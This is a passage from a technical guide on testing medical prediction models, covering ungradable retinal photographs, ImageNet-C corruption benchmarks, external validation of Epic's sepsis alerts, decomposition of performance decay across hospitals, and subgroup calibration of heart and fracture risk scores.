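The London results also show the opposite problem, where a system fails to flag visits that human graders classed as ungradable. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated sensitivity with and without these visits, which a safe system should flag. Including them lowered the sensitivity of one system, MONA, from 84.2% to 75.2%, and from 76.2% to 59.1% among patients aged 75 or over. The published counts imply that MONA flagged only about 36% of roughly 5,600 ungradable visits. It returned a negative result for the rest, although human graders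 could not tell whether those patients had the disease. Another system, EyeArt, flagged about 96%.

MONA may have been right about many of these patients, since software can sometimes read a picture that a person cannot. It also had the lowest false-alarm rate of the eight systems, so a buyer comparing only false-alarm rates would have preferred it. A screening model should be required to grade photographs that a clinician can read and to refuse the rest.

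### Corruption tests and ImageNet-C

In a corruption test, a developer damages good photographs and keeps their labels, instead of waiting for bad photographs to arrive from clinics. The standard example is ImageNet-C, the source of the pixelation and brightness tests in Google's study of retrained models. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it from 15 types of damage at five levels of severity, giving 75 damaged versions of the test set. There are three types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four effects of weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

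To summarise the results, let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the corruption error as

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)],

where AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that serves as the baseline. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. Without the division, corruptions that are hard for every model would dominate the average.

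A model can have a low mCE because it makes fewer mistakes on all photographs, including clean ones. The 2018 version therefore also defines a relative error, which subtracts each model's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 40% on clean images to 75% at every severity of some corruption, while a newer model's rises from 10% to 45%. The newer model has a corruption error of 0.6 but a relative error of 1, because the corruption raises both models' error by 35 points. In practice, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet models.

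mCE is a useful general benchmark for comparing training methods if everyone computes it the same way, though *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) cautions that researchers have used slightly different versions of ImageNet-C. mCE is less useful for deciding whether a model is fit for an eye clinic. Suppose one model has a corruption error of 0.70 on all 15 corruption types, and another has 0.65 on 14 of them and 1.40 on defocus blur. Both have an mCE of 0.70, but the second makes 40% more errors than AlexNet on the type of damage an out-of-focus retinal camera produces. The average also gives snow the same weight as defocus blur, and the 15 types include no equivalent of an eyelash or the shadow of a narrow pupil.

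The benchmark's rule is also that developers are not supposed to train models on any of the 75 corruptions, because the aim is to measure how models cope with unfamiliar damage. A clinic's developer has no reason to follow this rule. If the developer knows that clinics will send blurred photographs, training on blur is sensible, and the test then measures how well the model handles a known problem.

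### Synthetic damage and natural change

Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to changes that arose naturally in photographs. Training on more diverse data was the only intervention that helped with several natural changes. The classifiers were built for everyday photographs and most are long outdated, but the 2026 study of pneumonia classifiers described earlier found much the same for simple edits to X-rays.

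Google's identically trained retinal models diverged when the camera changed. A new camera can alter colour, resolution and field of view at once, so a blur test cannot replace testing on photographs taken with that camera. The case for corruption tests is stronger when the natural change is mostly blur or darkness, as it partly was in Thailand, but the artificial blur still has to resemble what the clinic's cameras produce.

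Recent benchmarks of degraded medical images focus more on whether a model stops answering when it should. MedQ-Deg, a 2026 benchmark, tested 40 models that take both images and text. It covered seven kinds of medical imaging, with types of image damage that radiologists helped calibrate. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply as the damage increased, but the models' confidence stayed high or even rose. If this also holds for a screening model, its developer can't rely on low confidence to trigger a refusal and needs a separate check of image quality.

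Hao and Floresca explicitly allowed three such models to decline to answer. On 2,930 undamaged retinal photographs, MedGemma was confidently right 55.4% of the time, confidently wrong 25.3% of the time, and declined 2.9% of the time. Ovis declined every photograph. Only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers for the next stage, in which the researchers added noise or blur in steps until the image was entirely black.

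For each set of images, they looked for the first step at which confident, correct answers were no more common than correct answers would be if a model always gave the most frequent answer. At that step, MedGemma still answered in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the type of damage. These percentages are not error rates for a clinic, because some of the answers were correct and the cases included only images that the model had got right when they were undamaged. The steps are preset amounts of noise and blur, and don't measure how often a nurse would take such a picture.

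### A corruption list for one clinic

A developer can tie the severity levels to a clinic by first recording which camera staff use, how the room is lit, whether patients get pupil-dilating drops, how fast the queue moves, and how the file reaches the model. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models in the Thai national programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. The developer can then use each entry in the record to choose a corruption to test. A fast queue makes motion blur more likely, an undilated pupil in a bright room lets in too little light, and a slow connection may require heavy compression. In *Replication study* (2018), which repeated a well-known retinopathy experiment, the ungradable photographs were out of focus, underexposed or overexposed.

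The next step is to collect a pilot sample, for example 1,000 consecutive photographs, including those that staff would normally delete. The sample should come from the places that will use the model. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that Temple University researchers found photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A pilot at an eye hospital would therefore underestimate how many photographs are unusable in primary care.

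Simple measurements of blur and exposure are enough to describe the sample. To measure blur, the developer can resize every image to the same dimensions and compute, at each pixel, the sum of the four neighbouring values minus four times the pixel's own value. The variance of this quantity over the retina is high when the image has crisp edges and low when it is blurred. The median brightness of the retina measures exposure. Neither measure is perfect. For example, a diseased retina has more edges than a healthy one, which affects the blur measure. It therefore helps to check on a few dozen images that low scores correspond to bad photographs.

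The developer then chooses the severities from the percentiles of these measurements. Suppose one pilot photograph in ten has a sharpness score below 60, and one in a hundred scores below 25. The developer takes clear photographs with a known diagnosis and blurs them until their typical score is 60 for the "one in ten" level and 25 for the "one in a hundred" level. The developer can now base the model's requirements on conditions in the clinic. For example, sensitivity must stay above 85%, the English standard for human graders, at the level of blur that one photograph in ten exceeds. With 1,000 pilot images, only ten lie beyond the most severe level, so the score that defines it is uncertain.

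Dark photographs are often blurred as well, and testing each fault alone would miss the combination. The developer can draw pairs of blur and brightness scores from pilot images and reproduce both in the same test image. Digitally darkening a good photograph also leaves out the graininess of a picture taken in too little light, so the developer should add noise.

Clinicians must then confirm that each degraded image is still readable, because the test relies on the correct answer staying the same. Two graders can read the images in random order without seeing the originals. If both give the original diagnosis, the model has to give it too. If neither can read the image, the model should refuse to diagnose it, and the developer moves the image to a separate test for refusals. Images on which the graders disagree help the developer decide where to set the quality threshold. With 200 photographs,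 two types of damage and four severities, each grader must read 1,600 images, which takes about 13 hours at 30 seconds each.

The pilot can also show whether the artificial damage is realistic. When nurses retake a bad photograph, the clinic has a poor and a good picture of the same eye, and the diagnosis made from the good one can be used for both. If the model does much worse on the poor originals than on artificially damaged images with the same scores, the list is missing something that happens in the clinic. These pairs exist only for eyes where a second attempt worked, so they will under-represent patients with cataracts, whose photographs may stay cloudy however often the nurse tries.

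## Sepsis alerts moved to new hospitals

Most of the differences between two eye clinics show up in their photographs, but a model that reads hospital records also depends on which patients a hospital treats, which tests its doctors order and how soon the results reach the computer. These differences can matter a great deal, as they did for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. Sepsis, an organ-damaging reaction to severe infection, contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives.

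Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which estimates risk by adding up weighted items from the patient's record. It produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic built it on data from three health organisations, covering 405,000 patient encounters according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

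### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan, which had contributed no training data. The study covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI).

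At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed. The other 40%, about 680 patients, had neither an alert nor prompt antibiotics, and an alert could have helped them most.

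A fall of 0.13 to 0.20 in AUC is large even for an external validation. Only about a quarter of the external validations in the radiology review cited at the start found a fall of 0.10 or more. Individual products can do worse. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* describes a tool that detected 89.8% of neck fractures in one large study and 54.9% in a later real-world evaluation.

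Epic disputed the Michigan study, partly over what counts as sepsis. The Michigan team combined criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, and said Epic had relied on billing codes instead. One of the researchers told IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another hospital's study of the same model that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Some of the gap may therefore come from the label rather than the move to a new hospital. A different alert threshold would not have closed the gap, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

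Lyons and colleagues later studied why the model's performance varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes their 2023 study, which covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. IHPI reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors, since a large cancer centre is likely to have all three.

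The prevalence of sepsis does not affect AUC by itself. But where most patients are seriously ill, those with and without sepsis look more alike and are harder to rank. Dutta and colleagues found this pattern in a revised version of the model. Its AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Counting only the scores that come before treatment

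A sepsis alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore evaluates the scores that models gave before treatment began. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020 and recorded when doctors ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can mean that someone already suspects sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

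For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off time, because an alert goes out the first time the score passes the threshold. They then moved the cut-off time earlier.

| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who are septic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient meets the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
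| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital and model, yet the AUC ranges from above Epic's own figures to slightly below chance. Kamran and colleagues also measured the AUC before particular orders. It was 0.61 before fluids and 0.53 before blood cultures, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It was 0.55 before the first treatment order of either kind and 0.49 before the first diagnostic order.

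For example, suppose a hypothetical model only checks whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Doctors order one for 80 of 100 septic patients, an hour before those patients meet the sepsis criteria, and for 190 of 1,900 other patients. The model detects 80% of cases, correctly raises no alert for 90% of the other patients, and has an AUC of 0.85. It also appears to give an hour's warning. But every patient has the same score before the order, so a test that uses only scores from before the order gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, and Google's kidney-injury models also had access to the timing of orders.

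Reliance on orders probably explains only part of the fall. An earlier cut-off leaves less information of every kind, and the median number of orders on record dropped from 79 to 22. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Roughly 0.09 of the fall in Epic's AUC therefore comes from testing earlier, and 0.06 from losing information about what clinicians had done.

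Taking each patient's highest score may also have pushed the result below 0.5. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours. A patient who stays longer has more chances to get a high score. If the scores were independent random numbers, a septic patient with 10 of them would have a higher maximum than a non-septic patient with 30 only a quarter of the time. The scores could therefore contain a weak early signal despite the AUC of 0.47. Comparing patients at the same number of hours after admission would avoid this problem.

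### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

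Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The original model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new version is an improvement.

Comparing Michigan's 0.82 with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the difference, however, because the new study also includes people who went home from the emergency department, and they are usually easier to tell apart from septic patients. Suppose a model ranks septic patients above other hospitalized patients 75% of the time, and above people who went home 96% of the time. If two thirds of the patients without sepsis went home, the overall AUC is 0.89. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of all patients went home from the emergency department, and the AUC was 0.89 overall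 but 0.75 among patients who were admitted.

The new version depends less on clinicians' orders. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUC before antibiotics or cultures under Sepsis-3, the sepsis definition used for training. But before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still write that performance did not degrade significantly. A separate measure of precision rose at the same cut-off, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed and makes the 0.75 hard to interpret.

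Even a warning before the formal onset of sepsis may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The model in the Boston study by Dutta and colleagues gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms. The survey may overstate the difference, because clinicians reading a case for a study of sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than doctors on a busy ward.

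The label also leaves out some of the patients for whom an alert matters most, those with sepsis that doctors never suspected. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if they had a culture and antibiotics, so the evaluation would treat a correct alert for one of these patients as a false alarm.

False alarms remain common. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the new version without retraining at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they instead compared patients at each hour after admission and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common way to reduce interruptions. The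 AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct.

### Four ways to test a move

A developer with data from several hospitals can hold out one hospital, train on the others and repeat this for each hospital. This shows whether a model depends on the habits of particular hospitals. The number of hospitals limits what the test can show, however many patients each one contributes. At the four systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, and a test at one system would not have shown that range. Results from hospitals that share software and procedures are also a poor guide to how a model will perform at one that works differently.

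Holding out a later period tests whether performance lasts as treatments, patients and record-keeping change. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on records from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. They saw no week-to-week decline in performance during the test. A later period at the same hospitals does not show how the model would perform elsewhere, and it can miss changes that happen after the test.

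Before the new hospital has outcome data, a tester can estimate the model's error there by reweighting the old hospital's patients. Each patient with record x gets the weight w(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the frequencies of that record at the old and new hospitals. If intensive-care patients are twice as common at the new hospital, each of them counts double. The tester then computes the weighted average error. The method assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals, and it cannot estimate the error for kinds of patients the old hospital never treated. A tester who does not know the new hospital's patient mix can instead look for the mix that gives the highest average error.

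In a silent run, the model scores real patients at the new hospital using the hospital's actual data feed, including its delays and missing values. Clinicians do not see the scores, so the run cannot influence treatment, but it also cannot show whether staff would respond to alerts or whether alerts would help patients.

Live alerts can distort their own evaluation. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to test live alerts because their hospitals depended on them for care. They checked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived and found no significant change.

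### How many cases a hospital needs

The precision of a local test depends mainly on the number of patients with sepsis, because patients without it are always plentiful. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases. With 100 cases and 1,900 other patients, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 for an AUC of 0.80 and about 10 percentage points for a sensitivity of 60%. With 400 cases and the same proportion of other patients, the margins shrink to about 0.03 and 5 points. A test with 100 cases would therefore detect a fall as large as Michigan's but could not distinguish an AUC of 0.82 from one of 0.85. Dutta and colleagues set their minimum using a method by Riley and colleagues, which starts from the precision the tester wants.

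Large hospitals reach these numbers quickly, but small ones may not. In the Boston study, two critical access hospitals, which are small rural-type facilities, had a total of 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the Sepsis-3 definition and 19 under Medicare's. Even at a large hospital, collecting enough cases from a subgroup takes longer. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months for the 2026 study, but only 32 were in Asian patients, so a sensitivity of 60% for that group would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Small hospitals could pool their results if they care for similar patients and keep records in the same way.

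### Where a fall comes from

Before explaining a fall in performance, the tester has to make sure that both hospitals label sepsis the same way and count scores up to the same cut-off. In the Boston study, the same scores had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three definitions the researchers used. Without a common definition, a difference in labelling could look like a failure of the model.

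The usual next step is to separate a change in who the patients are from a change in how their records relate to the outcome. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) for the model's average error on patients with record x at the old and new hospitals. With E₀ and E₁ for averages over each hospital's patients, and ℓ for the error, the change is

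E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The bracketed part is the effect of the new patient mix if the model kept its old error rate for each type of record. The last term is the effect of changes in the error rate within each type of record.

This last term can still combine a change in the disease with a change in how the hospital records it, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with different monitors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the actual features X from the recorded features X*. A patient's breathing rate is part of X, whether or not a nurse has entered it in the record. This distinction separates changes in the population, which alter P(X), from changes in recording, which alter P(X*|X).

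Suppose 20% of patients at the old hospital are in intensive care and 50% at the new one, where nurses also record breathing less often. To estimate the effect of less frequent recording, the tester deletes breathing readings from the old hospital's labelled records until they match the new hospital's schedule, then reruns the model.

| Step | Error on wards | Error in intensive care | Average error | Increase |
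|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | 10% | 30% | 14% | |
| New mix of patients | 10% | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| New recording schedule as well | 13% | 36% | 24.5% | 4.5 points |
| Actual result at the new hospital | 14% | 40% | 27% | 2.5 points |

Recording more often could recover about 4.5 of the 13 points. Retraining is more likely to help with the last 2.5, which include any real change in how a patient's condition relates to sepsis and everything the tester didn't model. The split also depends on the order of the steps. With the old mix of patients, the new recording schedule would account for only 3.6 points.

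How a difference between hospitals is classified also depends on the model's inputs. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, within one hospital, 95.1% of clinical variables had a significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect different numbers of patients. If a new hospital has more intensive-care patients, that is a change in population when the ward is one of the model's inputs, but it looks like a change in the relation between inputs and outcome when the ward is left out.

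Leest and colleagues show what happens when a tester assumes the wrong source of a change in the data, using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music-streaming subscription. Customers may appear less active because they listen less, or because a database fault replaced their activity counts with zeros. The researchers simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines missed cancellations and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

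When behaviour changed, reweighting was off by only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had not changed. When the database failed, reweighting was less accurate than assuming no change, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09, because it treated active customers with missing data as if they were inactive. In further experiments with simulated faults, estimates generally improved when the researchers reproduced the population change and the recording fault separately.

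Hospital records are harder to handle in this way because missing data may carry information. If doctors at the new hospital order lactate tests only for patients who worry them, deleting results at random from the old hospital's records would not reproduce their practice. The tester would have to learn when those doctors order the test and delete results to match.

### Which patients a fall affects

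Singh and colleagues also look for drops in performance concentrated in one group of patients. In their example, a model for predicting hospital readmission is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole difference came from a tenth of the patients, accuracy in that group would have dropped by 20 points. Their method, SHIFT, searches for these groups and then for the variables that might explain the drop.

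Someone who knows the clinical setting first chooses the smallest subgroup size worth investigating and the largest acceptable rise in error. SHIFT then runs one test for the effect of a new patient mix and another for the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Each test starts from the assumption that no subgroup above the minimum size exceeds the acceptable rise in error. If a test rejects this assumption, SHIFT moves to the second stage. Testing whether such a subgroup exists takes less data than estimating the rise in error for every subgroup.

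In the second stage, SHIFT checks whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the pattern. To test age, for example, it adjusts the original hospital's data to match the new hospital's age distribution, while keeping the relationship between age and the other features the same. If this reproduces the rise in error in every subgroup, within the chosen limit, age remains a possible explanation. To test whether a variable's relation to risk has changed, SHIFT models risk at the new hospital as a function of the old risk and that variable. Singh and colleagues report that, on real data, corrections aimed at the groups and variables SHIFT identified reduced the fall in performance.

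The second stage keeps every explanation that the data do not rule out. A small hospital with few sepsis cases can rule out very little, so it may end up with a long list of possible explanations. Its staff would then have to check these against what they know, for instance by asking whether the laboratory changed its equipment or the nurses changed how often they record vital signs.

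## Subgroup calibration of heart and fracture risk scores

Some models give doctors a percentage risk, and doctors treat patients above a threshold, so a model can fail a group of patients if its percentages are wrong for them. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, which helps doctors decide who should take a statin. FRAX, the Fracture Risk Assessment Tool, estimates the ten-year chance of a broken bone and informs decisions about osteoporosis drugs. A score that gives 5% to people whose real risk is 10% may rank them perfectly and still leave many of them untreated.

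Heart and fracture risk scores must be calibrated in every group of people on whom doctors use them. A stratified evaluation can test this. The hard parts are deciding which groups to check and finding enough heart attacks or fractures in each group.

### Measures of calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, O/E. O is the number of people who had the event, and E is the sum of everyone's predicted risks. If a score predicts 100 heart attacks in a group and 130 occur, O/E is 1.3 and the score underestimates the group's risk. Some papers report the inverse, E/O.

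Calibration-in-the-large also compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, often as a shift in log-odds. In *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool*, a model of falls and fractures in older adults ranked patients well in new data, with an AUC of 0.816, but its calibration-in-the-large was −0.874. Matching the event rate would require multiplying the odds of every prediction by e^(−0.874), or about 0.42, which would lower a prediction of 20% to about 9%.

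The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme. The tester fits

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the prediction),

and b is the slope. It should be 1. At a slope of 0.5, a person whose predicted odds are four times someone else's has only twice the odds in reality. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* used this regression to adapt existing diabetes scores to African and European populations.

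Expected calibration error (ECE) detects errors that cancel out in the total. The tester sorts people into bins by predicted risk and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |o_b − p_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the n people, o_b is the share of them who had the event, and p_b is their average prediction. Suppose a score gives 2% to 900 people, of whom 9 have a heart attack, and 20% to another 100, of whom 29 have one. It predicted 38 events and 38 occurred, so O/E is exactly 1. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018. That looks tiny, yet the score underestimated the risk of the high-risk people by almost a third. For rare events, an ECE is hard to judge without the rates behind it.

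### A million patients at Clalit

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a test of two heart risk scores on 1.1 million women. The ratio of expected to observed events (E/O) was 1.01 for one score and 1.03 for the other. The paper warns that such overall ratios can hide poor calibration in particular age groups or in one sex.

Barda and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, looked for these faults in the PCE and FRAX, using records from Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health-care organisation. They analysed 1,021,041 patients for the PCE and 1,116,324 for FRAX, and formed subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. According to Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial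 Intelligence Lifecycle*, the smallest subgroups had 5,000 people, and Barda and colleagues corrected the scores on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%.

Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in a substantial portion of the subgroups. After the correction, the variance of calibration-in-the-large across subgroups fell by 98.8% for the PCE and 94.3% for FRAX, which means the standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%.

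These figures also suggest that the original differences were mostly real. Even with a perfect score, the number of heart attacks in each subgroup would differ from the prediction by chance, and a correction learned from other patients can't remove that variation from the test set. Only 1.2% of the variance remained for the PCE and 5.7% for FRAX, so chance can explain little more than that share of the original spread.

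The test patients came from the same organisation as the patients used for the correction, so the study could not show whether the corrected scores would work elsewhere. The variance also compares only subgroup averages, which can be right even when the score overestimates risk for a subgroup's healthiest members and underestimates it for its sickest.

### Multicalibration

Checking one attribute at a time can miss errors in combinations of attributes. For example, a score might predict 5% for everyone in a population with two equally large ethnic groups, A and B, each half men and half women.

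| Group | Predicted risk | Observed risk | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Women in A | 5% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Men in B | 5% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Women in B | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |

O/E is 1 for men, for women, for A and for B, although the score is badly wrong for everybody. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example of a classifier that approves only Black men and white women.

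Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration as a stricter requirement. Let xᵢ be the predicted risk of person i and pᵢ* the true probability given the information in the record. For a subgroup S and a predicted value v, let S_v be the members of S whose prediction is v. A score is α-multicalibrated on a collection C of subgroups if, for every S in C and every v,

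|average of (xᵢ − pᵢ*) over S_v| ≤ α.

The subgroups may overlap, and C can include any group that a simple rule identifies from the records. The full definition exempts up to a fraction α of each subgroup, because some predicted values apply to too few people to check.

The choice of α needs care when events are rare. With α = 0.01, a prediction of 20% may correspond to a true rate between 19% and 21%, which is accurate enough for most decisions. But a prediction of 2% may correspond to a true rate between 1% and 3%, so O/E could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.5. The exemption also matters more, because in a subgroup where 2% of people have a heart attack, the exempt 1% could in principle include half of those who do. A developer of heart scores should therefore set a tolerance for O/E as well.

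### How the correction works

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated score. Their version begins by predicting 50% for everyone, but a developer can begin with an existing score. The steps are then as follows:

1. Divide the range of predictions into narrow bins.
2. Take one subgroup and one bin, such as women over 70 with predictions between 8% and 10%. Skip the combination if it contains too few people.
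3. Compare the average prediction with the share of these people who had the event.
4. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, add it to all their predictions. If the average prediction is 9% and the observed rate is 12%, everyone in the combination gets three more percentage points.
5. Continue with the other combinations, and repeat the whole cycle until a full pass finds no gap above the tolerance.

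The algorithm usually needs more than one pass because the subgroups overlap. Raising the predictions for women over 70 also raises the average prediction for all women and for everyone over 70, so the algorithm must check those groups again.

The process has to end because each correction lowers the total squared error, Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ*)², by at least a fixed amount. If m people have an average gap of δ, adding δ to their predictions lowers the total by mδ², and the algorithm only corrects large gaps in reasonably large groups. The total starts no higher than the number of people and can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

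The same reasoning explains why the correction doesn't have to make a score less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of scores, there is a multicalibrated score whose mean squared error is less than 6α above that of the best score in the set. This guarantee is too loose to be useful for rare events, so developers have to measure the effect on accuracy. With α = 0.01, it allows an extra error of 0.06, but if 2% of people have the event, predicting 2% for everyone gives an error of at most 0.02.

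Repeatedly comparing a score with the same sample of patients can overfit the score to that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the comparisons, a technique from differential privacy, which was designed to keep statistics from revealing facts about individuals. Barda and colleagues relied on test patients whose data the algorithm had not used.

### Why nobody can check every subgroup

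A computer can check a few hundred subgroups quickly, but 30 yes-or-no attributes define about 200 trillion (3³⁰) subgroups, because each subgroup can require, exclude or ignore each attribute.

Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst subgroup without listing every subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. In that problem, a computer receives examples whose labels may not follow any exact rule. If some rule in a given class predicts the labels better than chance, the computer must find a rule that also beats chance, though perhaps by less.

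Finding a subgroup with an unusually high false-alarm rate is equivalent to a learning problem. Suppose we take everyone who did not have the disease and label each person by whether the model flagged them. Such a subgroup is then a rule that predicts these labels, so a learning algorithm that finds the rule has found the subgroup. Conversely, given any labelled examples, we can treat the labels as a model's decisions and have an auditor search for a subgroup flagged unusually often. A fast auditor that always worked would therefore give a fast general solution to the learning problem, which computer scientists believe does not exist even for simple rules such as "over 70 and diabetic". Kearns and colleagues proved the equivalence for false positive rates and for the share of people flagged, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a matching result for multicalibration.

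These results concern the worst case. In real data, regression and other standard methods often find good rules, and they can also find badly served subgroups. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit a model of crime rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes. A tester can confirm any subgroup found this way on fresh data, but one may exist even if the search finds none. The search therefore gives less assurance than a full check of a short list. Searching for groups that no recorded attribute defines is harder still.

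### How many events a subgroup needs

In practice, a shortage of events usually limits an audit before computing time does. If O events occur in a subgroup, chance makes that count vary by about √O, which is a relative error of 1/√O. The standard error of ln(O/E) is therefore about 1/√O, treating the predictions as fixed. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio r if

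O ≥ [(1.96 + 0.84) / ln r]².

For r = 1.3, ln r is 0.262 and the requirement is about 114 events. If 2% of people have the event, that means 5,700 people.

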